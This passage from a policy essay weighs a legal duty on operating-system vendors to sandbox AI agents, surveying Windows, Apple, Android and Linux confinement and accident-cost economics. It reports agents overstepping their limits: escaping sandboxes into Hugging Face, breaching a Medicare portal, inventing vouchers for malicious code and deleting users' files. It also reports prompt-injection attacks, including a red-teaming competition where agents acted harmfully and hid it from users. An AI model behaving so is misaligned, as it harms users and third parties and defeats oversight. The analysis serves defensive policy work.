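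The wording of a duty also determines whether it adds to or reduces the responsibilities of model developers and agent developers. Suppose the law treated an agent developer as having done enough once it used the vendor's sandbox. If a planted instruction then led the agent to send a customer database to an address on the permitted list, the vendor could say that its sandbox had worked, and the agent developer that it had used the sandbox. The model developer, whose model obeyed the instruction, might have no duty. A law meant only to add a duty would have to state that using the sandbox is no defence for harm the sandbox could not prevent. Even then, some agent developers might spend less on their own checks.

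### Finding the vendor

Debian is a version of Linux that volunteers assemble from thousands of separately written programs. Its kernel comes from one project and bubblewrap, a common sandbox tool, from another. If the vendor is whoever supplies and updates the system, Debian's volunteers are the vendor. They can offer the kernel's mechanisms and publish documentation, much of which already exists. A binding deadline for repairs would be harder to justify, because they have no customers to pay for the work and may need other projects to make the repairs. A refusal built into the system would have almost no effect, since anyone may change the code and remove it.

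A legislature could exempt such groups, as California's did in a bill on age checks passed in August 2026. The bill excludes anyone who distributes a system under terms that let recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it, which CyberInsider reads as covering Debian, Fedora and Ubuntu. But a company backs Ubuntu and sells support to businesses. An exemption based on the licence would therefore release some organisations that could well afford to make repairs. One based on whether the supplier earns money from the system would better fit the exemption's purpose.

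On a modified Android phone, the duty could fall on at least two companies. Google develops Android, but a phone maker may change it, add its own programs and control many of the updates. The California bill defines an operating system provider as a company that "develops, licenses, or controls" the software, according to Linuxiac's *California Bill Adds Open-Source Carve-Out to Age Verification Rules*, so both companies might qualify. Both might also dispute this, because much of Android is open source, and the digital-rights group EFF finds it unclear how the bill's open-source exemption applies to an open-source system inside a commercial product. A confinement duty could be divided according to what each company controls. Google would supply and repair the common mechanism, and the phone maker would have to pass on the repairs and not weaken the limits.

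When an agent runs inside a web browser, the browser maker is a better candidate than the operating system vendor for a duty over what the agent does on websites. The operating system treats the browser as one program, or a group of related processes, with the user's open email and bank accounts inside it. It can stop the browser from reading a folder, but it generally cannot tell whether the user or the agent clicked "Send". The browser maker can distinguish the two. The operating system vendor remains responsible for the rest of the device. Microsoft's list of security boundaries suggests that a browser maker can accept such a duty, because it includes a promise that Edge will not let an unauthorised website bypass the rule that keeps one site's data from another.

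If an agent runs in a company's data centre and uses a person's email account from there, the vendor of that person's laptop operating system cannot confine it, so the cloud operator has to. Microsoft, for example, runs each copy of its Azure SRE Agent, which looks after cloud systems, in its own micro virtual machine. This protects the operator and its other customers, but, as with PocketOS's database, only the remote service can limit what the agent does with a valid login. A duty that applied only to operating system vendors would not cover the email agent, even though it could do the same damage to the person's mailbox as an agent on the laptop.

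A vendor already knows who made its own assistant and which program it is. It is harder to decide whether the duty covers parts of the system that the vendor regards as trusted. Microsoft has previewed connectors through which agents can organise files and change Windows settings with the user's consent. If Microsoft's own assistant could reach the same functions by a private route, a rule about "third-party agents" would leave out an agent that comes with the computer. Applying the same default limits to the vendor's agents and third-party agents would close that gap and also affect competition between them.

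### Recognising an agent

Vendors have begun to identify agents in several ways. Agent 365, Microsoft's management service for employers, looks for known products by name, starting with OpenClaw. GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code are to follow. Google identifies agents by what they can do. Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) reports a new settings page for "agents that can access info or take actions within apps". According to Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, Windows can also tag processes that an agent drives, so that an employer can distinguish the agent's actions from a person's.

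A list of named agents misses any agent that nobody has added. A test based on what a program can do may catch too much, since screen readers for blind people also read what is in an app and press its buttons. Tags work well when the agent's developer cooperates, which may be enough to cover the large companies whose agents most people use.

None of the three works for a plain script. A few lines of Python can run the same loop as a commercial agent, but their author may not have thought of them as an agent, and there is no company to register or tag them. The operating system detects only the Python interpreter, which also runs many ordinary programs.

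Wiesen's team met a version of this problem with a program it controlled. Windows Firewall could block `python.exe` in general but not just the copy that Codex had started, so OpenAI's sandbox needed extra user accounts. OpenAI in effect labelled its own agent, which someone writing a quick script has little reason to do.

Watching for connections to model providers would not solve the problem either. A model can run on the laptop itself, and a program may call a model only to summarise an email and take no action. From outside, an agent's first request can look exactly like a request for a summary, because the difference lies in what the program does with the reply.

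### Confining every untrusted program

A legislature could avoid having to define an autonomous agent by requiring vendors to confine all untrusted programs, whether or not they use AI. MXC already works on this basis. Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, describes it as a layer for "untrusted code or dynamically generated workloads", and developers can put a plugin, a single tool or a whole agent inside it.

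One advantage of the broader duty is that a company could not avoid it by calling its agent an automation tool. It would also cover scripts, malicious software packages and older malware, all of which exploit the same ambient authority. The programmer Alpert (2025) observes that desktop systems have separate user accounts, but people do all their work in one. They have no good way to let a program reach everything except a password manager, a bank account and some stored login keys. Fixing that weakness only for agents would leave every other program able to exploit it.

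The most immediate objection is compatibility. The developer of Sandvault, a tool for confining agents on Macs, reports in *Sandboxing all the way down* that macOS does not allow one sandbox inside another. Apple's build tools use sandboxes themselves, so they fail when run inside one. He found a workaround, but a vendor that confined everything would need to solve such problems for software of every kind. Backup programs and debuggers also need unusually wide access, and users who are constantly asked to grant exceptions may start approving them all.

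The word "untrusted" also brings back part of the problem the broader duty was meant to avoid. In the July deletions, the agent came from a well-known company, and `rm` is a standard part of macOS. A system that confined only unfamiliar programs would have let both run. The untrustworthy part was the command the model had written. To catch it, the vendor would have to confine everything a program starts on a model's instructions. The vendor would then again need to know which programs take instructions from a model. Confining familiar programs as well would avoid that, but it would break much more software.

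A more modest rule would protect a few valuable places, such as stored login keys and the personal folder as a whole, from every program that lacks an explicit exception. This would not require defining an agent and would leave most software unaffected. Controlled Folder Access is similar, but it targets apps that may be malicious, so it might well allow an ordinary deletion command from a reputable agent. To prevent a repeat of the July incident, the system would have to stop any program from deleting a whole personal folder and give users a separate way to do so deliberately.

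## What Windows, Apple's systems, Android and Linux provide now

Windows, macOS and Linux each give developers some way to confine an agent, but a coding agent runs unconfined unless its developer, its user or an employer chooses to confine it. iOS and Android confine every app, including agents, and an ordinary user cannot turn that off. Premise 4 is that without a duty, vendors will not supply confinement well enough or people will not use it well enough. On computers, the claim about supply now looks weaker than the claim about use, because vendors have begun to supply confinement but mostly leave it to others to switch on.

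### An account for the agent on Windows

In October 2025 Microsoft announced Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks, types and scrolls in a person's own apps, and a way to confine it. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes an agent that has its own standard user account and works in an "agent workspace", a contained environment with its own desktop. The user shares files with the agent as they would with another person who has an account on the PC.

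Because the agent runs under a separate account, the Windows kernel checks that account's rights when the agent tries to open a file, rather than the rights of the person who started the agent. The separate desktop limits how much of the user's screen the agent can see. Microsoft also said that the workspace relies on recognised security boundaries that it will defend, so a way out of the workspace should count as a vulnerability.

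The workspace limits an agent's access to files only loosely. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), an agent in the workspace can request access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Early preview builds gave agents access to all six as soon as someone turned the feature on. Later builds let the user choose "allow always", "ask every time" or "never allow" for each agent, but the choice covers all six folders together. Someone who wants an agent to tidy Downloads must therefore also give it access to Documents and Pictures, where most people keep their tax returns and family photographs. Login keys are usually stored elsewhere in the user's personal folder, where the agent can't reach them.

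Microsoft states on the same page that an agent's rights should be "granular, specific and time bound". Permanent access to six folders meets none of these criteria, but it is much narrower than the authority Codex had in full-access mode in July.

The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the PC. The same setting enables Copilot Actions, Microsoft's own agent, which can't run while the setting is off. Leaving it off doesn't affect Claude Code or a Python script, which still start under the user's account. Microsoft requires an agent to carry a signature from a trusted source only if the agent integrates with Windows. The signature lets Microsoft block the agent later if it proves harmful.

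### How MXC applies a policy

Microsoft's MXC toolkit, released in finished form on 7 October 2026, is meant for agents from any developer. The developer builds MXC into the agent program, which then passes MXC each command with a policy. In Microsoft's sample, published with the preview, a Python command could read the folders that hold installed tools and write only to temporary folders. It had no network access and could run for at most 30 seconds. MXC found the tool folders by checking what was on the machine.

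It then translates the policy into settings for a sandbox that the system already has. The sandbox is bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. On Windows it is a "process container" based on AppContainer, which gives the process its own identity with almost no rights until the policy grants some. The operating system enforces the policy and the contained program cannot change it, so code that the model generates cannot widen its own permissions.

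AppContainer did not suit Codex in 2025 because Codex's needs could not be specified in advance. MXC seems to reduce this problem by letting the agent program write a new list of what it needs for each command, whereas an ordinary app declares its needs once, on publication. A build tool that needs an unlisted folder will still fail. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that in such cases agents will be able to explain which permission stopped them, ask the user or an administrator to act where that is supported, or choose a safe alternative.

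MXC also has an audit mode that helps developers write the policy. A developer runs a trusted tool once, and MXC records what the tool accesses and produces a policy from the record. The sandbox is off during that run, so the mode is unsafe for untrusted code. If the tool reads a folder it doesn't need, the policy will presumably allow access to that folder from then on.

Microsoft offers two main levels of isolation. Process isolation restricts a program and any others it starts, within the user's own session. Session isolation is meant for agents that run for a long time or need a desktop. It runs the agent under a separate account, as the agent workspace does, and blocks its access to the user's clipboard, windows and input devices. Without that separation, a program could draw a fake password prompt on the user's screen or send keystrokes to the user's other programs. However, the first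 version of session isolation supported only sessions without an interactive desktop, so agents that need to click on things could not use it.

MXC's virtual machine support is still experimental. *Microsoft eXecution Container*, a set of notes by an independent developer, describes two virtual machine back ends (the components of MXC that do the isolating). One of them, Nanvix, starts in about 100 milliseconds and uses about 100 megabytes of memory, according to its documentation. It starts that quickly only on Windows, where it can load a saved snapshot, and on Linux it boots from scratch every time. MXC therefore doesn't yet have a finished virtual machine option for agents that run code from strangers, which is the case Microsoft itself gives for using a small virtual machine.

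### What became of the preview's warnings

According to the developer's notes, on 6 October, the day before the release, Microsoft removed the preview's warning against relying on MXC as a security boundary but did not change any back end at the same time.

Some of the gaps have closed. Windows now enforces a list of forbidden folders, either directly or by temporarily adding a deny rule to the files' permissions, so a developer can allow a project folder but exclude the keys inside it. In the preview, programs on Linux and macOS could ignore the proxy meant to filter their traffic, a flaw shared by the first sandbox Wiesen's team built for Codex. In the finished version, programs that ignore the proxy cannot connect to the network.

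Support for network rules still varies between systems. The Windows preview could not block outgoing connections or filter them by host, so the website policy, with its three permitted destinations, would not have worked there. *Microsoft Execution Containers* now describes policies that list network destinations. On macOS, MXC still rejects rules that name a host or a numerical address, and according to its documentation developers should put the list on a proxy instead. Willison complained about this on the discussion site Hacker News, noting that Anthropic's sandbox tool uses the same Apple mechanism and supports lists of permitted domains. The Mac can evidently enforce such a list, but with MXC the developer has to do more of the work.

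It is less clear whether MXC now counts as a security boundary. AppContainer is on Microsoft's published list of boundaries, so Microsoft should fix an escape from AppContainer itself. But if MXC mistranslated a policy and gave a process access to the wrong folder, AppContainer would have worked as designed, and that commitment might not apply. Removing the warning about MXC also does not commit Microsoft to treating it as a boundary. The notes still treat MXC as a guardrail against accidents rather than a barrier against a determined attacker, which seems about right for now.

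There is little independent evidence about its strength. Security researchers at Origin read the code in June and explained how each back end enforces a policy, but they did not test whether the isolation holds. On Hacker News, one commenter had approximately zero confidence in it because the documentation seemed to him to be written by a language model. Another claimed to have escaped the sandbox but posted no evidence when asked, so that claim deserves almost no weight.

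A more useful complaint was about the size of the code, which one commenter counted at about 350,000 lines. Another replied that at least half of those were comments or tests. Anderson's panel required that anything enforcing access limits be checked completely, and even the remaining code is a lot to check. The objection applies only partly to MXC, because MXC prepares the policy and the operating system enforces it. But a mistake in preparing the policy could still give an agent access to a folder that should be off limits.

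### What an employer can require

Intune, Microsoft's service for managing an organisation's computers, comes closest to making confinement compulsory on Windows. An administrator can set folders to "deny", "read-only" or "read-write" and apply the rules to all known agents that use MXC or only to some (Nair, 2026, *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access*). In November 2026 these policies were still in private preview and covered only process isolation.

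The rules also depend on the agent's cooperation, because they determine how Windows responds when a compatible agent requests a container. If an agent never requests one, the employer has to find it and restrict it by other means. In Nair's example of why an employer would care, a company blocks a laptop from its email because the laptop fails a security check, and the user asks an agent to fetch a message instead, which may get round the block.

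Even a compatible agent may be only partly confined. Microsoft describes a setup for coding agents in which the agent runs in the user's session and its tool calls can run in containers. The agent program keeps the user's full authority, and confinement covers only the commands that the agent's developer sends to MXC. This would have stopped the July deletions, which came from commands, but it would not help if an attacker took over the agent program itself.

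### Macs and iPhones

With Apple's App Sandbox, users in effect write an app's access policy by choosing files, without having to think of it as a policy. A sandboxed Mac app starts with access to its own storage and little else. When the user picks a file in the ordinary "Open" dialog, macOS adds that file to what the app may access.

Apple has required App Sandbox for apps in the Mac App Store since 2012, but not for software installed from elsewhere, which is how coding agents generally reach a Mac. App Sandbox would suit these agents badly anyway, because the folder a user chooses may hold the source code while the compilers, package stores and settings the agent needs are scattered around the disk. Codex, Claude Code and Microsoft's MXC therefore use Seatbelt instead. Microsoft has promised developers a stable interface throughout MXC version 1, but on the Mac that interface depends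 on `sandbox-exec`, a command Apple has deprecated.

A separate set of privacy permissions also applies to programs from outside the App Store. Since 2019, macOS has asked the user before an app opens the Desktop, Documents or Downloads folder. The permission belongs to the app the user sees, which for a command-line agent is usually the terminal it runs in. Someone who gave the terminal access to Documents a year ago to run a backup has also given access to every agent they start there today. The permissions don't normally protect the folder where developers keep their login keys. Windows' agent workspace has almost the opposite gap, since it blocks access to the keys but offers access to the documents. The macOS permissions did not prevent Shumer from losing nearly all his files.

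Apple also supplies a much stronger barrier for anyone willing to work in Linux. Its open-source tool `container` gives each Linux container its own small virtual machine, whereas Docker Desktop runs all of them in one. If an agent in one container exploited a flaw in the Linux kernel, it could reach another agent's container under Docker Desktop, but Apple's tool would still confine it to its own virtual machine. Kheddache (2026), in *reShapr on apple/container*, compared the two tools on one Mac and found that Apple's was no faster but used almost no resources when idle. His company had just added support for Apple's tool to its own software.

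The tool, Apple's strongest confinement, needs a Mac with an Apple processor and runs only Linux programs. That is enough for the online shop in the earlier example, because most web software runs on Linux. But the tool cannot confine an agent doing work that requires macOS, such as building an iPhone app. Apple's build tools run only on macOS, and they are also the tools that fail inside a second sandbox.

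On the iPhone, every app from an outside developer must run in a sandbox. None of these apps can open a command line or start another company's program, so an agent like Codex, which works by running whatever tools it needs, could not work that way as an iPhone app. An assistant acts in other apps through functions that those apps publish. It can add a calendar entry if the calendar app offers that function, but it cannot delete the calendar's files. Apple regularly fixes flaws that let apps escape these sandboxes on both systems, so in practice it treats the sandboxes as security boundaries.

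### Android

Android has run every app under its own user account, enforced by the kernel, since its first release. Microsoft began doing roughly the same for agents seventeen years later. An agent app on Android cannot read a banking app's files, whatever its model outputs. The more pressing risk on a phone is that an agent uses the banking app as the phone's owner would.

Google has built two ways for agents to act in other apps. One is App Functions, which lets an app publish particular actions with fixed inputs, such as "create a note", for authorised agents to call. The app's developer chooses these actions, so an agent cannot empty a notebook unless the app offers a function for that. This confines the agent well, but it works only for apps whose developers have published functions.

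Computer Control is for everything else. Android opens the app on a virtual display, which exists only in software, and the agent views and taps that display while the user carries on with the real screen. The agent doesn't see messages that arrive on the user's screen, and its taps cannot land in the wrong app. This resembles a separate session on Windows, except that the Windows session belongs to the agent's account, while the app on Android's virtual display is still signed in as the user. The agent therefore has the user's authority within the app, and if it misreads a shopping list, it can charge the wrong order to the user's card.

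Only callers on an approved list may use Android's Computer Control. The list keeps malicious apps away from a powerful function, but it also excludes some honest developers, and the EU has ordered Google to open Android features to rivals. An agent without access may instead use Android's accessibility service, which exists for people who cannot use a touchscreen. With the user's permission, that service lets an app read and operate whatever is on the main screen. A narrow list could therefore lead some agents to use a service with weaker limits than Computer Control, which Google built for them.

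The settings page for agents that Android Authority found in a test version of Android 17 lets users supervise this access. Employers can switch off App Functions on phones they manage, or stop agents from using them to cross between work and personal apps. With these controls, users and employers can decide whether an agent may act in other apps, but they have much less say over what it does there. For example, a user who wants an agent to compare prices in a shopping app but never buy anything has to rely on the agent or the app to enforce that limit.

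Some Android phones also have a terminal from Google that runs Debian in a virtual machine. A command-line agent inside it can use ordinary Linux tools without touching the phone's apps. Users have to enable the terminal first, so mostly developers will use it.

### Linux

Codex's Linux sandbox, and Sandlock in Wang and Zheng's tests, use features available to anyone without a vendor's permission, and rely mainly on three of them.

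- Namespaces give a process its own view of the system. Its file tree might contain the website's repository and the standard tools, and no personal folder at all, so a command to delete the personal folder would find nothing.
- Seccomp filters system calls, the requests that a process makes to the kernel. It can forbid a whole type of request, but it cannot read file names, so it can't allow one folder and refuse another.
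- Landlock, part of the kernel since 2021, fills that gap. A process gives up access to all but the listed folders, needs no administrator rights to do so, and cannot take the access back. Anything it starts inherits the limits.

A developer usually combines them. Bubblewrap, for example, builds a sandbox from namespaces and can add a seccomp filter.

All of this depends on the kernel being sound, and 2026 was a bad year for kernel security. *The Good, the Bad, and the Container* (Wiederhake, 2026) lists three flaws that attackers could use to break out of containers or take over the machine. One had been in the kernel since 2011, and a public exploit for it gave any local user full control in five seconds. The exploit for another was ten lines long and worked every time. An attacker could put those ten lines in a web page and trick an agent that runs code into running them.

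The remaining flaw was in the code that handles network traffic, and an attacker needed the ability to create network namespaces. Containers have that ability by default, so a feature that helps confine programs also gave them a way to attack the kernel. Ubuntu's developers were already worried about this kind of exposure, and since 2024 Ubuntu has restricted which programs may create namespaces without administrator rights. As a result, a bubblewrap sandbox that works immediately on Fedora may need extra setup on Ubuntu. Both policies are reasonable, and agent developers have to support both.

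No single company could set a standard form of confinement for Linux. Kernel developers fix flaws, and each distributor decides when its users get the fixes and which features are on by default. Several companies have built their own layers on top of Linux. NVIDIA's OpenShell packages confinement for continuously running agents under a written policy. Red Hat Enterprise Linux comes with SELinux, a system of labels that the kernel checks in addition to ordinary file permissions. It is on by default, and Red Hat uses it to isolate containers from one another and from the host's files. But programs that a person starts from their own account, including coding agents, normally run under a label that imposes hardly any limits. An employer could write a stricter label for agents, but writing SELinux policy requires specialist knowledge.

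A developer who works with OpenShell asked on Hacker News why everyone ships a separate sandbox instead of agreeing on one policy format. The reply was that MXC has to work on several operating systems and OpenShell did not meet that requirement. But Microsoft had already announced in June that NVIDIA was bringing OpenShell to Windows by building it on MXC. This may give agents a shared format, but it would be Microsoft's, and no Linux distributor has to adopt it.

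### How the systems compare

The table grades each system by the five possible duties, from offering a mechanism to refusing to run unconfined agents.

| System | Offered to agent developers | Documented and stable | Defended as a boundary | On by default | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 11 | MXC to everyone; agent workspace in preview | MXC since October 2026, on version 24H2 or later | Agent workspace and AppContainer; unclear for MXC's own policies | No | No, though employers are testing rules for agents that use MXC |
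| macOS | App Sandbox and Linux virtual machines; Seatbelt only through a deprecated command | App Sandbox yes, direct use of Seatbelt no | Yes, in practice | Only prompts for some folders | Only in the Mac App Store |
| iOS | App sandbox to everyone | Yes | Yes, in practice | Yes | Yes |
| Android | App sandbox to everyone; Computer Control to approved callers | App sandbox yes; agent features are new and changing | App sandbox, in practice | Yes for files, less so for actions in other apps | Yes for files, less so for actions in other apps |
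| Linux | Kernel features to everyone | Kernel features yes; distributions differ in what they allow | Kernel flaws get repairs, at each distributor's pace | No | No |

The first column weakens the case for a duty that only required vendors to offer a mechanism, since every vendor already offers one and no law required them to do it for agents. The demand seems to be commercial. Millward reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on stage with Microsoft's Satya Nadella that agents without MXC would be a "nonstarter". Huang has products that depend on MXC, so he was not neutral, but this sort of pressure from a large customer or partner does lead vendors to build sandboxes.

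Wiesen found nothing suitable on Windows in September 2025, and Microsoft released the finished version of MXC thirteen months later. A legal duty already in force might have shortened that gap, but a legislature that started work in September 2025 would probably not have finished before Microsoft did.

The later entries in the table seem to support a duty more strongly. On Windows, macOS and Linux, a person who installs an agent and changes no settings gets whatever confinement the agent's developer chose, and the operating system adds little. On phones, the vendor chose the confinement before agents existed, and nobody has to think about it. It is doubtful that vendors could bring the phone approach to computers now, because decades of desktop software rely on programs being able to reach one another's files. An employer who wants the same protection on Windows and Linux also cannot tell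 from the documentation whether two sandboxes running the same policy would withstand the same attack.

According to Millward, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenClaw, Replit and a few others supported MXC at its release, and Claude Code, Perplexity and Manus were among those expected to follow. These are some of the most widely used agents, and a year earlier the list would have been empty. But "support" can mean that an agent always runs in a container or only that the user can choose this from a menu. In notes on MXC, a developer could not confirm from its code or documentation that Codex uses it at all, and Codex has its own Windows sandbox. Millward does not say how many people run an agent inside MXC.

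The share of agent sessions that run confined would decide premise 4, but even Microsoft may not know it. MXC sends usage data only if the agent's developer opts in, the user consents and the employer's policy allows it, and copies built from the source code send Microsoft nothing. This is good for privacy, but it means that a regulator who wanted to know whether the voluntary approach was working would have to ask the agent developers, who can at least count how often their users turn the sandbox off.

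## Who should be responsible when an agent does harm

Premise 3 is that the operating system vendor can supply confinement more cheaply or more reliably than anyone else. Wiesen's account of Codex on Windows gave it only mixed support. Legal scholars and economists have long studied the more general question of who should pay for an accident that several people could have prevented.

### The cheapest cost avoider

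Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar at Yale, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. A loss should therefore fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost, even if that party would not ordinarily be considered at fault. If an agent deletes the family photographs because a user gave it a careless instruction, the user made the mistake. But a limit on deletion in the operating system might prevent a million such mistakes for far less than it would cost to make users careful.

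Often nobody knows who the cheapest cost avoider is. Calabresi's answer was to put the loss on whoever could most easily get the right party to act, by paying it or bargaining with it. This counts against a vendor duty. If agent developers had to pay for the files their agents destroyed, the largest of them would demand better sandboxes from Microsoft and Apple. A few large developers can bargain with a few vendors much more easily than a vendor can bargain with hundreds of developers. The law could then get vendors to provide sandboxes without imposing a duty on them. The weak point in this argument is the developers' leverage. Apple, for example, still deprecates the command that their Mac sandboxes rely on.

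Calabresi's principle picks out a party but doesn't fix how much that party should spend. Judge Learned Hand dealt with that in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. On this test, a party that omits a precaution is careless when

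B < P × L.

After the July deletions, OpenAI made its agent check the target of a deletion command before running it. The burden of adding this check was presumably small, since it is a modest piece of software, while the loss was everything a person had saved. The probability of such a loss is harder to estimate, but with millions of sessions even a tiny probability would justify the check.

Neither principle describes what companies will do if left alone. In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson (not the Anderson of the 1972 panel) argued that security often fails because the people who could protect a system do not pay when it fails. In disputes over cash machines, he wrote, American banks had to refund a customer unless they could prove the customer wrong, so they had good reason to prevent fraud, while British banks could usually blame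 the customer and grew careless. He also cited the economist Hal Varian's point that people might spend $100 to protect their own computer from attack, but hardly a dollar to stop it attacking someone else's.

Agents fit this pattern well. When an agent deletes a home directory, the user loses the files, the agent's developer loses some reputation, and the operating system vendor loses almost nothing. The user chose the settings, but usually without knowing the risks.

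### A worked example with invented figures

The figures in this example are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose that agents cause $1bn of harm a year, 60% of it on users' own devices. If 200 agent developers each built their own sandbox, they would spend a total of $400m a year and stop 30% of the on-device harm. If operating system vendors built shared sandboxes instead, these would stop 50% of that harm for $240m a year, including what agent developers spend on connecting their programs.

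| | 200 developers' sandboxes | Vendors' shared sandboxes |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $400m | $240m |
| Harm prevented if 60% is on devices | $180m | $300m |
| **Net result** | **−$220m** | **+$60m** |
| Harm prevented if 40% is on devices | $120m | $200m |
| **Net result** | **−$280m** | **−$40m** |

The vendors are by far the cheaper avoiders in both cases. But if only 40% of the harm occurs on devices, their sandboxes cost more than they save, and a law requiring them would be a mistake. With the other numbers unchanged, the sandboxes break even at 48%. Premise 3 can therefore be true while premise 5, that a duty would not cost more than it saves, is false.

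No one has measured how much of the harm done by agents happens on laptops rather than elsewhere. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation group METR, includes 24 incidents from public documents, and METR believes that most of them happened in real use. But 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and the other three from OpenAI. The catalogue can't be used to estimate the laptop share because its contents depend on which companies publish and what they choose to describe.

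The average also hides a big difference between developers. On average, each of the 200 spends $2m and prevents $0.9m of harm, so by Hand's test the typical developer is not careless if it builds no sandbox. But if one company's agents caused 40% of the on-device harm, its sandbox would prevent $72m and would be worth building at ten times the average price. The vendors' advantage is therefore mainly over small developers. It is much less clear that somebody else should build their sandboxes for OpenAI or Anthropic.

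There is a further catch, which I think matters more than the exact percentages.

The comparison assumes that developers drop their own sandboxes once the vendors supply one. If they do, the duty saves $160m of spending and prevents another $120m of harm. If they keep their own as well, perhaps because the vendors' versions differ between systems, the duty costs an extra $240m and prevents the same $120m of harm. Several large developers have already built sandboxes and may well be reluctant to give them up.

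### What model training leaves over

The cheapest cost avoider might instead be the model developer. If developers could train a model never to obey planted text, nobody would need a sandbox against prompt injection. A large public competition tested how close they had come to doing so.

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran the competition with sponsorship from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several AI companies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse the results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios in which an agent did an ordinary job with tools, with code or on a simulated screen. Contestants controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or a comment in a file. To win, they had to make the agent take a particular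 harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, show no sign of it in its final reply to the user. In one scenario, contestants had to write a marketing email that made an assistant mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model failed at least once, as CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also emphasises. Even Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final count.

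These rates don't translate directly into risk for an ordinary user. Contestants could read the agent's conversation in advance and knew which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. But real attackers can keep trying. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas. At a rate of 0.5%, a thousand poisoned pages would produce about five successes.

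The models also date from 2025, and developers have released several generations since. Gray Swan has repeated the competition, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection. In Trajectory Labs' later test of Claude Code's auto mode, none of 720 attempts succeeded, which suggests real progress. But even if those attempts were all independent, the result would rule out only attack success rates above about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. That limit is barely below Opus 4.5's rate in the competition, which used different attacks.

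Training helps a great deal but is not enough. The seventeenfold gap between the best and worst models had little to do with general ability, and Dziemian and colleagues attribute it mostly to how each company trains its models. A model developer that neglected this training would miss an inexpensive way to prevent harm.

The competition is weaker evidence for a duty on operating system vendors than it first appears. Its designers chose harmful actions close to the agent's job, such as adding a back door to code it was supposed to fix. A kernel would allow most of these. Dziemian and colleagues call for defences around the model that limit what agents can do and keep untrusted text from steering them. An operating system can help only with the first.

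### Three incidents away from the user's device

The best-known agent incidents of 2026 happened on computers that a rule for desktops and phones would not have covered. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got round controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. The agents ran on virtual computers in the cloud. OpenAI had trained the models, set the tasks, chosen the network limits and reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do.

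A duty on Microsoft or Apple to confine agents on laptops would have changed nothing here. Extending the duty to server systems might have helped a little, but the agents were already in sandboxes and got out through flaws in services that OpenAI had connected to those sandboxes. OpenAI's failure to contain its own agents seems too little evidence to support a vendor duty on the grounds that developers in general are poor at confinement, because many agents in this test were actively looking for weaknesses. Nobody has shown that a vendor's sandbox would have withstood them either.

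AISI had a different kind of failure later the same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber-security exercise. In 10 of them, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

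No agent escaped its sandbox in this incident. The sandbox worked as configured, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the model developers' filters. Only AISI could have set a narrower policy, and it is now building finer network controls. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, which does favour confinement on ordinary computers. A general duty to confine untrusted programs would make that precaution easier, although the agent this person needed protection from was running elsewhere.

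In the Australian case, OpenAI gave an internal agent a routine research task on medical spending in June. The agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that investigators had found no evidence that the agent reached personal information. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI again controlled the agent and its internet access, the government controlled the portal, and no laptop vendor was involved.

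In all three cases the organisation running the agent was in the best position to prevent the harm, because it chose the network access, the safeguards and the monitoring. This point also applies outside laboratories. The Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD (2026), recounts a news report about a personal assistant that booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had approved neither step. An agent on an ordinary phone could do the same through a legitimate connection, and the person harmed would be a stranger, as in Varian's example of a computer that attacks someone else's.

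### Moral hazard and joint duties

If vendors had to contain every agent, model developers might put less effort into training their models to resist planted text or avoid destructive commands. This would be moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear the consequences. OpenAI's July test shows that a developer can reduce safeguards while relying on containment, since it ran models with reduced safeguards inside sandboxes that it expected to contain them. But OpenAI did this because safeguards would have hidden the abilities it wanted to measure, so the test doesn't show that a company would neglect a model it meant to sell.

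On the invented figures, training that halved all agent harm would be worth $500m a year without confinement. If the vendors' sandboxes stopped half of the on-device harm, $700m of harm a year would remain, and the same training would be worth $350m. A model developer that paid for all the harm would then have 30% less incentive to invest in training. Part of that reduction would be sensible, because paying twice to prevent the same harm is wasteful. The remaining incentive would still be large, mostly because a sandbox on a laptop does little to prevent harm elsewhere.

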